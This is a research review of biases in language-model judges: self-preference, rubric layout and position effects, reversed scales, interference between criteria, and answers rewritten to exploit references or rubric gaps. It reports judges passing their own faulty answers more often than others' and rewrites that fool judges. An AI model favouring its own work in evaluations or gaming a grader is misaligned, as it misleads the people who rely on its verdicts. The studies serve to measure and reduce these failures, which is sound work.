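Clear criteria do little by themselves to stop a judge from favouring its own answers. Self-preference falls more when the judge also gets facts it can't reliably work out alone, such as whether a program runs. A panel of judges helps too, but doesn't remove the bias.

*Co-Eval* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combined written criteria with computed measurements and cut self-preference by up to 0.4903 places in a ranking of six answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) gave judges completely objective yes/no criteria. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were still over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if it was their own. These results seem to conflict, but they can both be true, partly because very little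 of Co-Eval's improvement comes from its criteria.

### How Co-Eval works

Co-Eval uses a small model to write the criteria and a larger one to judge.

1. The planner, a fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B, reads a short description of the task and writes up to five criteria. It divides ten points among them, for example two for robustness, and describes what a low, middling or high score means.
2. A program searches a library of about 50 computed metrics for those whose descriptions resemble each criterion, and keeps at most three per criterion.
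3. The planner rewrites the description of each metric to explain what a high or low value means for that criterion.
4. The judge sees all the answers together with their metric values, and scores them on one criterion at a time.
5. The program adds up the scores. Criteria with more points count for more.

For Python code, the metrics include a compiler check, two scores from a tool that looks for bugs and messy code, and a measure of how complicated the code is. The judge may overrule these metrics, and in a test with padded answers, it still ranked some faulty answers first even though a metric had detected the error.

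The criteria are response-blind, and because the planner doesn't see the individual question either, every coding question gets the same ones.

To measure self-preference, Wu and colleagues had six models answer the same questions and then judge all six answers.

self-preference = average over questions of max(0, average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model)

This measure is almost the same as the one Ansari and colleagues later used, except that it counts negative differences as zero, which makes it sensitive to noise. Suppose a judge places its own answer one place too high on half the questions and one place too low on the other half. It has no bias on average, but it scores 0.5. Anything that makes judges agree more will lower the score, including showing them all the same compiler result.

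### What the criteria contributed

Wu and colleagues tested the parts of Co-Eval separately on one task, writing short Python programs, with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge. Agreement is the correlation between the judge's scores and those of three human programmers. The last column shows how often the judge prefers a longer answer to which the researchers added a deliberate error.

| What the judge gets | Self-preference (places) | Agreement with people | Preference for longer, faulty answers |
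|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 0.671 | 0.223 | 0.219 |
| All answers together | 0.489 | 0.453 | 0.981 |
| All answers, planned criteria | 0.476 | 0.489 | 0.878 |
| All answers, metrics | 0.402 | 0.443 | 0.247 |
| All answers, planned criteria and random metrics | 0.463 | 0.438 | 0.349 |
| All answers, planned criteria and matched metrics (Co-Eval) | 0.392 | 0.547 | 0.143 |

Self-preference fell by 0.279 places, and about two thirds of that came from showing the answers together. The metrics account for another 0.084 to 0.087 and the criteria for 0.010 to 0.013, depending on which is counted first. The table has no confidence intervals, and the criteria's share could easily be noise. Wu and colleagues also attribute most of the reduction in bias to the metrics, especially compilers.

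The criteria did more for accuracy. Agreement with people rose by 0.324, the largest gain in the paper, but 0.230 of that came from showing the answers together. Adding criteria raised agreement by 0.036 without metrics and by 0.104 with them. Metrics without criteria slightly lowered agreement, so a judge seems to need the criteria to use the metrics well.

Showing the answers together also raised the preference for longer, faulty answers from 0.219 to 0.981, and criteria alone reduced it only to 0.878. Adding the metrics solved most of that problem, presumably because extra code doesn't in itself improve a compiler's results.

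A short proof in the paper helps explain which metrics are worth adding. If an evaluator corrects the judge's scores with a metric in the best linear way, then

new squared error = old squared error × (1 − ρ²)

The paper defines ρ as the metric's correlation with human scores, but in its derivation ρ is the correlation with the judge's errors. A metric that correlates at 0.5 with those errors removes a quarter of the squared error. A metric can correlate well with human scores and still not help, if the judge's scores already reflect what it measures. A compiler is a good candidate because judges are often wrong about whether code runs.

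Wu and colleagues report lower self-preference for all six judges on all four tasks: code, mathematics, finance and mental health counselling. However, they published the breakdown only for code. Counselling has no equivalent of a compiler, and its metrics estimate qualities such as sentiment and empathy.

### Criteria that a program can check

Pombal and colleagues used unambiguous criteria. They drew them from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions such as "use no commas", and from 177 LiveCodeBench programming problems with 5,685 tests in total. They turned each instruction or test into a yes/no criterion. A program can count commas or run the code, so the researchers knew the correct verdict for every criterion, while the judges had to decide by reading.

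Twelve models answered the prompts and then judged all the answers, including their own. The researchers looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and counted how often each judge marked them as met.

relative rate = share of its own failures that the judge passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

"Unrelated" excludes the judge's own model family. A rate of 1 means no self-preference, and a judge that is equally lenient to all models also gets 1.

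For example, Qwen3-235B's answers failed 65 criteria on IFEval. As a judge, it wrongly marked 52 of these failures (80%) as passes. It did the same for an average of 61.66% of the failures by the nine models from other families. Its relative rate is therefore 80 ÷ 61.66 = 1.30, so it was 30% more likely to overlook a failure in its own answers than in theirs.

| Benchmark | Judge | Own failures passed (%) | Unrelated models' failures passed (%) | Relative rate | Difference (points) |
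|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Gemma 3 4B | 98.6 | 95.8 | 1.03 | 2.8 |
| IFEval | Qwen3-235B | 80.0 | 61.7 | 1.30 | 18.3 |
| IFEval | GPT-5 | 21.9 | 14.9 | 1.47 | 7.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-235B | 6.3 | 7.6 | 0.83 | −1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8 | 57.9 | 1.34 | 19.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7 | 16.6 | 1.78 | 13.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 38.0 | 1.9 | 20.15 | 36.1 |

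On LiveCodeBench, six of the twelve judges had a relative rate above 1.5. The evidence from IFEval is weaker. Eleven judges had a relative rate above 1, but the paper reports only two of those as statistically significant. GPT-5's rate of 1.47 is based on 7 mistakes in 32 chances.

Comparing judges by their relative rates can also mislead. Gemma 3 4B passed nearly everything on IFEval, so its rate couldn't have exceeded 1.04 however much it favoured itself. GPT-5's rate of 20.15 is high partly because it almost never overlooked other models' failures on LiveCodeBench. GPT-5's difference of 36 points is still the largest in the table, but it isn't fifteen times Llama's.

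On IFEval, the open models showed clearly stronger self-preference when they compared two answers than when they gave yes/no verdicts using the same criteria. But asking for one overall score limited self-preference about as well as asking for separate verdicts. The benefit therefore seems to come from avoiding a direct comparison, not from splitting the judgment into criteria.

### Favouritism or the same mistake twice

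GPT-5 fails fewer tests than the other models, so its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and another model had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own code as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12.3 times as likely to pass its own as Qwen3-235B's.

That rules out the simplest version of the objection, but not a related one. If GPT-5 misreads a problem, it may write code that fits the misreading and later approve the code for the same reason. A rival's code might fail the same test because of a bug that GPT-5 can detect. So the judge could be repeating an error rather than preferring its own work. This would distort a ranking of models just as much, but hiding the author or rewriting the style wouldn't fix it.

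Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suggest that the difficulty of the questions explains most of the self-preference measured in earlier studies. They took questions that the judge itself got wrong, replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer, and checked whether the judge favoured its own more. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared with the other model's answer. Some judges were still clearly biased. On one set of general questions, Qwen2.5-32B favoured its own inferior answers by 11.9 percentage points.

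Familiar style is another possible cause. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it, and a model's own text is usually predictable to it. When Pombal and colleagues compared only the most predictable answers, self-preference disappeared on IFEval but stayed at 1.48 on LiveCodeBench.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style as a factor by having ten models each pick 20 story elements from a list of 200 fixed sentences. Judges then scored the selections on a four-part rubric. After controls for quality and strictness, self-preference was practically zero among the eight judges that used enough of the scale to be informative. With the other two included, it was 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.

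However, even with the rubric, those judges scored selections marked "your own selection" about 0.4 points higher than selections marked as another model's, whether or not the label was true. Ansari and colleagues found a slight effect in the opposite direction when they showed real model names, so the wording of the label probably matters.

### Medical criteria, and which kinds are worst

HealthBench tests medical chatbots on 5,000 conversations with 48,562 criteria written by people. No program can check most of the criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five large judges as the standard. They calculated how much each judge raised or lowered each model's score, after subtracting the judge's general leniency.

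Gemma 3 4B gave its own answers 10.9 points too many out of 100, and GPT-5 gave its own 4.6 too many. Differences of that size could change the order of a leaderboard. But five of the twelve judges gave their own answers 0.2 to 2.1 points too few. Six other judges also gave Gemma's answers 3 to 5 points too many, so part of the 10.9 must come from something other than self-preference.

The standard also has a weakness, because the five judges include models from the same family as each model tested. When the researchers excluded GPT-5's family from the majority, GPT-5's relative rate rose from 1.54 to 1.67, so the published figure is probably an underestimate.

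Pombal and colleagues also estimated which criteria make judges more generous to their own answers than to other models' answers. Each number below is the factor by which a feature multiplies the odds of an overly generous verdict on the judge's own answers, on top of its effect on other models' answers.

| Feature of the criterion | Extra odds for own answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Communication theme | × 6.5 | 1.1 to 38 |
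| Emergency referrals | × 2.2 | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| Global health | × 2.1 | 1.1 to 4.1 |
| Complex responses | × 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Describes a fault, such as "is overly verbose" | × 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.16 |

The estimate for communication is the largest but also very uncertain. A separate category for communication quality showed no extra self-preference, so the estimate doesn't mean that every criterion about writing quality is risky. The effect of criteria that describe a fault is small but better established. The length of a criterion made no clear difference.

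### How far a panel helps

The usual remedy for self-preference is to let several models vote. Pombal and colleagues formed a panel from the largest judge in each of five families. On LiveCodeBench, the relative rate fell from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's code and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On IFEval, it fell from 1.47 to 1.10 for GPT-5 and from 1.30 to 1.19 for Qwen3-235B, but no change on that benchmark was statistically significant.

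The remaining 4.18 probably isn't all self-preference. A majority of five needs three votes, so at least two other families had to make the same mistake for the panel to pass a faulty GPT-5 program. The panel's rates also roughly follow coding ability, from 4.18 for GPT-5 down to 0.41 for Gemma 3 27B, so judges in general seem to miss strong models' mistakes more often.

Pombal and colleagues' analysis doesn't test their conclusion that a panel works because its judges are accurate. It predicts the average of the members' individual relative rates before any vote, and that average is actually higher in panels with more accurate members.

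A panel of judges is less useful when its members make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly the errors of nine judges from seven model families were correlated when they judged whether one sentence follows from another.

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average error correlation)

With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent ones. The best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel on all three main datasets. These results are less discouraging for self-preference than for accuracy, because a panel can dilute one judge's favouritism without becoming any more accurate.

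Averaging the judges' ranks dilutes this bias. GPT-5.6 Sol's rank bias on medical answers is 2.94 places, so its own vote would still lift it by 2.94 ÷ 8 = 0.37 places in an average over all eight judges. Leaving out that vote removes the advantage and takes no extra work.

Stopping a model from judging its own answers doesn't stop it from favouring other models in its family. In *Who Judges Matters*, no model judged its own answers, but judges from all four model families still gave their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did. The choice of panel changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel balanced across families. Evaluators should therefore exclude judges from the same family as the model that wrote the answer where possible, or at least report results by judge.

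### Why both results can hold

The biggest difference between Co-Eval and the study by Pombal and colleagues is that Co-Eval's judge gets outside information. An objective criterion, such as one for LiveCodeBench, specifies exactly what the code has to do. This removes disagreement about the standard, but the judge can still make many mistakes in working out whether the code meets it. Co-Eval's judge gets part of that answer from a compiler.

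Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, separated the effect of the rubric from that of the official answer more directly. Models from two families graded exam answers with a full rubric, with only the official answer, or with neither. Agreement was 0.880 with the full rubric, 0.888 with only the official answer, and 0.628 with neither, on a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable.

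Lin also found no self-preference with the full rubrics. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave slightly higher marks to Claude's answers, and the gap was larger when GPT was the judge. The main test had only 24 questions. Lin doesn't report self-preference without the official answers, so it's unclear whether those answers prevented it.

The measures also differ and can move in opposite directions. For example, a judge might pass 40% of its own failed answers and 30% of other models'. If those rates fell to 4% and 2%, the gap would shrink from 10 points to 2, but the relative rate would rise from 1.33 to 2. Something like this may have happened when Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged IFEval at low reasoning effort instead of the default. Its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, and its relative rate from 0.98 to 1.56.

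Ranks and scores can also give opposite results. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own medical answers 2.22 places higher than outside judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower out of 5, possibly just because it is a strict marker. It would show self-preference on Co-Eval's measure but the reverse in a comparison of raw scores.

The two studies use different baselines. Wu and colleagues test whether a judge becomes less biased than it was before, while Pombal and colleagues keep the criteria in place throughout and test whether any bias remains. Because Pombal and colleagues never ran a judge without criteria, their results can't show that criteria are useless. Ansari and colleagues did, and found that removing the rubric made little difference. But their criteria were broad, so more specific ones might do better.

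### A judge with its own criteria

None of these studies directly measures self-preference in a judge that writes its own criteria. Pombal and colleagues took their criteria from existing benchmarks. Co-Eval's came from a separate planner, which isn't quite neutral because it started as Llama-3.1-8B, one of the six models whose answers it helped to grade. Wu and colleagues didn't check whether the planner's criteria suited Llama's answers. In Branch-Solve-Merge, GPT-4 wrote the criteria and judged comparisons that included its own answers, but the study didn't measure self-preference directly.

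Criteria may not stop a judge favouring its own answers, because a model's criteria are likely to reflect the same idea of a good answer that shaped its answer. If the plan includes a reference solution, as plans in EvalPlanner and PlanJudge can, the model may make the same mistake there as in its answer. Response-blind planning wouldn't prevent this, since the model can repeat its preferences and mistakes without seeing its answer.

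A simple experiment could test whether a judge's criteria favour its own answers. In the baseline that Sun and colleagues used, a judge writes four to seven yes/no checks from the question alone and then applies them to two answers. Researchers could make one of those answers the judge's own, and repeat the test with checks written by a model from another family. If the judge rated its own answer higher with its own checks than with the other model's, and other judges did too, the criteria themselves would be biased.

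## Biases that the rubric itself brings in

Even a rubric with sensible criteria can bias a judge through its layout. Chen and colleagues argue that explicit criteria make an evaluation harder to distort because they give the judge something firmer to go on than surface cues, but a rubric has surface cues of its own, such as the order of its score options, the numbers attached to them and the other criteria on the list. When researchers changed these cues but kept the answer the same, the scores changed. In most of their tests the judge scored one answer at a time, so ordinary position bias can't explain the shifts.

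### Scoring as a multiple-choice question

A judge that scores an answer from 1 to 5 often gets a description of each score. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, point out that this makes scoring a multiple-choice question with five options. The judge could favour a description because it is listed first or last, just as it could favour the first or last answer when comparing answers.

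To test this, they listed the descriptions in ten orders. Five orders count up from different starting points (1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and so on), and five count down in the same way, so each score appears twice in each position. If a judge gives a summary a 4 regardless of the order, it will pick each position in two of the ten runs, or 20% of the time. This holds even for a judge that gives many more 4s than 1s, so any departure from 20% shows a preference for a position.

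The table shows how often six open models picked the first and last options when they scored news summaries and short stories.

| Judge | Summaries, first (%) | Summaries, last (%) | Stories, first (%) | Stories, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8 | 16.8 | 26.4 | 18.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3 | 21.1 | 19.2 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4 | 22.9 | 17.4 | 24.3 |
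| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6 | 24.3 | 21.3 | 24.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5 | 31.4 | 13.9 | 29.3 |

Gemma-3-27B chose the last option for 31.4% of summaries, so the order of the options must have changed at least 11 of every 100 verdicts. Rubrics usually list the top score last, so Gemma's bias toward the last option should inflate its scores, while GPT-OSS-20B's bias toward the first should lower them. Model size doesn't predict the bias, since the larger GPT-OSS model had almost none and the larger Gemma model had the most.

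Xu and colleagues also estimated how strongly each position attracts a judge, using a model in which

appeal of an option = fit with the answer + liking for that score + liking for that position

and the odds of choosing an option grow exponentially with its appeal. The last term varied across positions with a standard deviation of 0.72 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B. For Gemma, moving an option to a position one standard deviation more attractive roughly doubles its odds. For GPT-OSS-120B, it raises them by about 16%.

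Changing the prompt only partly reduced the average spread. An instruction to ignore the order cut it by 1%, step-by-step checking by 8%, and two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, by 34%. More reasoning had no consistent effect on the two GPT-OSS models.

Reducing the scale to two options did not remove position bias. Gemma-3-27B picked its favored position about 59% of the time, rather than the 50% expected without bias. Five of the six judges had their weakest bias with three or five options, and the bias was usually stronger with two or nine.

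### Averaging over orders

Because each score appears equally often in each position, averaging the judge's ten scores cancels a steady preference for any position, but it doesn't necessarily make the judge more accurate. Xu and colleagues compared how well this average and the average of ten runs in the usual order correlated with human scores. Varying the order gave a clearly higher correlation in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by as much as 0.083, and never a clearly lower one. Ten random orders did about as well as the balanced set. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the gain and five gave 87%, so an evaluator needn't use all ten.

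Some of that gain may come from averaging rather than removing bias. The judges ran at temperature 0, which makes a model give nearly the same output every time, so averaging ten runs in the usual order would have changed the score little. Averaging over different orders also gives scores such as 3.7, which can separate answers that would tie on whole-number scores.

The order also affected which answer won. In three datasets with four answers per question, the top answer changed on 15 to 41% of questions when the averaged scores replaced those from the usual order. Ties may explain part of this, because whole-number scoring often gives two answers the same score and averaging can separate them by a fraction. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no position preference, yet its top answer still changed on 21 to 38% of questions.

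Even without descriptions, a rubric can bias a judge that scores several criteria at once. In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues moved each criterion through every position in the list. Position had a statistically significant effect on scores in 58 of 60 combinations of judge, dataset and criterion. The average gap between a criterion's best and worst positions was 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, and the largest gap was 0.80. When engagement came first, Qwen3.5-9B scored stories 0.52 points above its average for that criterion, and when it came fourth, 0.25 points below. The judges in this test gave scores without explanations, so position might have less effect on a judge that analyzes each criterion.

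### Letter grades, Roman numerals and reference answers

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) changed other parts of the same kind of prompt. Their standard version listed the scores from 1 to 5 and had no reference answer. They reversed or shuffled the list, replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer marked 5. The table shows the percentage of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers with human ratings.

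| Judge | Listed 5 to 1 | Random order | Letter grades | Roman numerals | Reference answer marked 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2 | 30.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2 | 34.9 | 30.5 | 33.0 | 36.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 35.4 |

Most changes were small. When GPT-4o changed a score because the list ran from 5 to 1, the score moved by 1.2 points on average. Some of the changes would also have happened without a new layout, since a judge can give different scores to the same prompt. The researchers didn't run the standard prompt twice to measure how often each judge does this.

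Some changes improved agreement with human ratings. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human ratings on BiGGen Bench rose from 0.567 to 0.584 with the reversed list and to 0.595 with the random one, while Qwen3-8B's fell from 0.509 to 0.483 with the random list. Li and colleagues recommend descending lists or letter grades and warn against random orders, but their results vary too much between judges to support a general rule. Their warning doesn't necessarily conflict with the advice from Xu and colleagues, who averaged several random orders instead of relying on one.

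The reference answer changed the most scores, but many of those changes were probably corrections, because scores matched human ratings best when the judge was given a reference answer marked 5.

References with lower marks caused more problems. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write reference answers for scores 1 to 4. DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen judges then tended to give other answers the same score as the reference. A reference marked 2 was also worse than one marked 5, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the mark from the effect of the text. Testing the same reference with different marks would separate them.

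### Turning the scale upside down

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, made 1 the best score and 5 the worst, and kept the criteria the same. They converted the results back with

converted score = lowest possible score + highest possible score − reversed score

so on a five-point scale a reversed 2 becomes 6 − 2 = 4. They also ran the normal prompt twice so that, like Lukassen and colleagues, they could subtract the judge's ordinary inconsistency.

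The table shows results for six of the seven judges on news summaries. The direction effect is the first column of figures minus the second, calculated before rounding.

| Judge | Same score on a repeat (%) | Same score with the scale reversed (%) | Direction effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1 | 65.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7 | 80.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.2 | 70.5 | 7.7 |
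| GPT-5-mini | 79.6 | 75.5 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2 | 81.9 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6 | 77.9 | 2.7 |

The reversal explains most of Gemma-4-31B's score changes, because Gemma nearly always repeats its own scores otherwise. GPT-5.4 changes many scores even without the reversal. The middle column alone hides this difference and would make Gemma look as reliable as GPT-5.4. Across five benchmarks, the reversal's effect exceeded 2 points in 30 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. It reached 33.3 points for Gemma on MT-Bench, where the judges used a ten-point scale.

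On the summaries, the reversal affected six of the seven judges least when they checked whether a summary agreed with its source, and most when they scored coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges rely on the numbers when they have nothing concrete to check. GPT-5.4 doesn't fit this explanation, because the reversal affected it most on agreement with the source. Safety doesn't fit either, because judges were sensitive to the reversal even though the safety criteria were fairly explicit.

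Nearly every real rubric gives the best answer the highest number, so a judge that makes mistakes on a reversed scale may still be accurate on a normal one. Averaging a score from each scale agreed better with human ratings than a single normal run in 13 of 14 settings, but it took twice as many runs. When every method used two runs, averaging across the two scales didn't clearly beat both the average of two normal runs and the average of two reversed runs in any of 20 settings.

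### Interference between criteria

A long rubric raises another problem. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers from Peking University and Tencent use "rubric interference" to mean that the verdict on one criterion depends on which others are in the prompt. Without interference, for any two lists R and R′ that both contain criterion r,

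verdict on r with list R = verdict on r with list R′

They tested this by comparing verdicts on each criterion alone and in the full list, comparing short lists with longer ones, shuffling the list, and adding irrelevant criteria from other conversations.

On HealthBench's medical answers, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict for 88.7% of criteria whether it judged them one at a time or together in a list. Every verdict matched for only 36% of answers, since one changed verdict prevents a full match. With ten independent criteria, 88.7% agreement would produce a full match only 0.887¹⁰ ≈ 30% of the time. Ordinary randomness can't explain the changes, because the judges gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when they repeated an evaluation.

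The criteria interfered with each other more as the list grew longer. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with scores from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's scores changed by an average of 0.20 points when it judged two criteria together instead of separately, and by 0.36 points when it judged eight.

The team then trained judges to resist interference with a method called SARA:

1. The model judges an answer on all criteria at once and writes an analysis of each.
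2. A program splits the text into one analysis per criterion.
3. A slowly updated copy of the model reads each analysis with only that criterion in the prompt, and calculates how likely each word would be.
4. Training moves the model's own word probabilities towards those of the copy.

The method needs no human labels. The table shows the percentage of answers whose verdicts all matched between separate and joint judging. FLASK covers general instructions and has three criteria per answer.

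| Judge | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22 → 34 | 22 → 59 | 41 → 52 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34 → 38 | 23 → 52 | 41 → 55 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36 → 36 | 25 → 42 | 41 → 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 → 18 | 12 → 34 | 24 → 41 |

SARA trains a judge to reach the same verdicts when it judges criteria together as when it judges them separately, but those verdicts can still be wrong. Before training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of HealthBench verdicts when it judged the criteria together and 72.9% when it judged them separately. Training lowered the joint figure to 73.1%, though the other three judges' joint agreement rose by 0.4 to 2.9 points. A related criterion may sometimes supply useful context, which SARA would train the judge to ignore.

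Asking about one criterion per call avoids interference between criteria and requires no training. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls in its main runs and in a later repeat with more expensive judges such as GPT-5.6 Terra. But judging criteria separately can miss the larger point, as the *ReIFE* method did on LLMBar's deceptive pairs.

### Guessing the verdict without the answer

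In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's verdict can be predicted from the wording of the criterion. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, judged four chatbots' answers against HealthBench's yes/no criteria. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion, without the question or the answer.

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of passes predicted correctly + share of failures predicted correctly)

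The classifier scored 80 to 88% on this measure, depending on the chatbot, compared with 50% for guessing. Its ordinary accuracy on Gemma's answers was 82.6%, while always predicting the more common verdict would have been right about 89% of the time on the main test set.

Predictable verdicts can still be fair, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. A teacher who reads only the exam questions can often predict which ones most students will get wrong. Training the same classifier on verdicts from a program that checks the answers, like the programs that check IFEval's formatting instructions, would be a useful control. The judge's verdicts would suggest a shortcut only if they were more predictable than the program's.

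Bagaria and colleagues also tested the judge directly. For each of 493 criteria, another model wrote one answer meant to meet the criterion and one meant to break it. The judge got both verdicts right for 37.7% of the pairs and both wrong for 17.8%. For the remaining 44.4% it gave both answers the same verdict, so its average accuracy was about 60%. That is a poor result, although some of the answers may not have met or broken the criterion as intended.

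The reverse test kept the answer and turned the criterion into its opposite. The verdict changed as expected for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's. The judge said that 82% of Gemma's answers failed both versions of the criterion. That can be correct, because an answer that never mentions a doctor fails both "tells the user to see a doctor" and "tells the user not to see a doctor". The evidence for a shortcut is therefore suggestive at best, and a stronger judge might respond much better to both changes.

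### When extra material misleads the judge

*Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether answers can exploit the material a judge uses. The first part of its benchmark, ComplexEval, has 1,056 pairs of answers in which one answer is known to be better. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each worse answer to take advantage of a reference answer or a rubric. Judges then scored every answer on its own, with and without that material. The table shows how many points of accuracy the judges gained or lost when they had the material.

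| Judge | Original answers, reference | Original answers, rubric | Rewritten answers, reference | Rewritten answers, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | +2.7 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | +4.0 | +1.7 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +4.7 | +0.5 | −1.7 | −0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | +0.6 | +0.4 | −4.5 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +3.1 | +3.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | +2.8 | +0.6 | −1.0 | −0.1 |

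On the original answers, a reference added 3.0 points on average and a rubric added 1.0. On the rewritten answers, the reference subtracted 1.5 points and the rubric subtracted 1.0. One point is about 11 pairs, so many of the individual losses could be noise, but all twelve changes were losses.

Most of the drop in accuracy came from rewriting the answers. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 69.2% to 59.7% on answers rewritten to exploit a reference, even though it wasn't given the reference. Some of those answers may really have improved, since borrowing from a good reference can make an answer better.

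Reasoning models lost more accuracy from the extra material than their non-reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek-R1 lost more than V3 with both kinds of material, and QwQ lost more than Qwen2.5. But R1 and QwQ were still slightly more accurate than those counterparts, even when they had the material and were judging the rewritten answers.

The second part of ComplexEval tests specific weaknesses. For creative writing, some rewrites copied a reference's format or approach. Others exploited a gap in the rubric or an overlap between its criteria, where a good impression on one criterion can raise the scores on the rest. The table shows the percentage of texts whose score rose by at least half a point.

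| Judge | No rewrite | Reference's format | Reference's approach | Gap in the rubric | Overlapping criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 12 | 19 | 15 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15 | 19 | 45 | 27 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 20 | 44 | 15 | 22 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 19 | 28 | 52 | 29 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 8 | 22 | 53 | 18 | 34 |

Rewrites that followed the reference's approach raised the success rate by 15 to 45 points compared with no rewrite. Those that exploited overlapping criteria raised it by 14 to 26 points, and those that exploited gaps in the rubric by 8 to 12. Reasoning models were no easier to fool with a gap than ordinary models, so their weakness here seems to lie more in references and overlapping criteria. DeepSeek-R1 wrote these rewrites, however, so its high scores as a judge may partly reflect self-preference.

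A more precise rubric stopped gap-exploiting rewrites from working on some judges. On role-playing dialogues, where the rubric took off points for particular faults, the three non-reasoning models raised scores about as often with these rewrites as without them. The rewrites still worked on the reasoning models. QwQ raised scores 30% of the time with them and 15% without, and R1 did so 25% of the time with them and 13% without.

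Long rubrics also made judges overlook faults. When Li and colleagues planted up to 20 faults in a dialogue, a judge scoring all dimensions together found at most about 15. Scoring one dimension at a time, the judge no longer had that limit, but it reported one or two faults in dialogues that had none.

### Free-form plans

A free-form evaluation plan can avoid some of these effects because it doesn't need a scale or a list. But rewriting the rubric as prose isn't enough to avoid them. When Xu and colleagues put the five score descriptions in a paragraph instead of a list, position bias became 21% stronger. Free-form reasoning doesn't prevent interference between criteria either. Qwen3-14B was about as inconsistent on ResearchQA when it reasoned at length before scoring as when it didn't, and SARA helped it less when it reasoned at length because its reasoning mixed several criteria in the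 same paragraph.

The studies didn't test plans of the kind that PlanJudge uses, so the middle column of the table is mostly inference.

| Effect | Would it arise with a free-form plan? | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Order of score options | Yes, if the plan describes the levels of a scale. No, if the judge only names a winner. | Score a sample with the options in three to five orders. |
| Labels and scale direction | Only if the plan uses grades or scores. | Change the labels or reverse the scale, convert the results back, and subtract the changes that occur on a plain repeat. |
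| Order of criteria | Probably, because a plan lists checks in some order. | Shuffle the checks but state the same priorities. |
| Interference | Probably, if one call covers several checks. | Judge each check alone and compare the verdicts. |
| Wording of a criterion | Possibly. | Give the judge one answer that clearly meets the check and one that clearly breaks it. |
| Pull of a reference answer | Yes, if the plan includes a worked answer. | Add a correct answer that takes a different route, and score it with and without the reference. |
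| Gaps in the rubric | Yes, because no plan covers everything. | Add a serious fault that the plan doesn't mention. |

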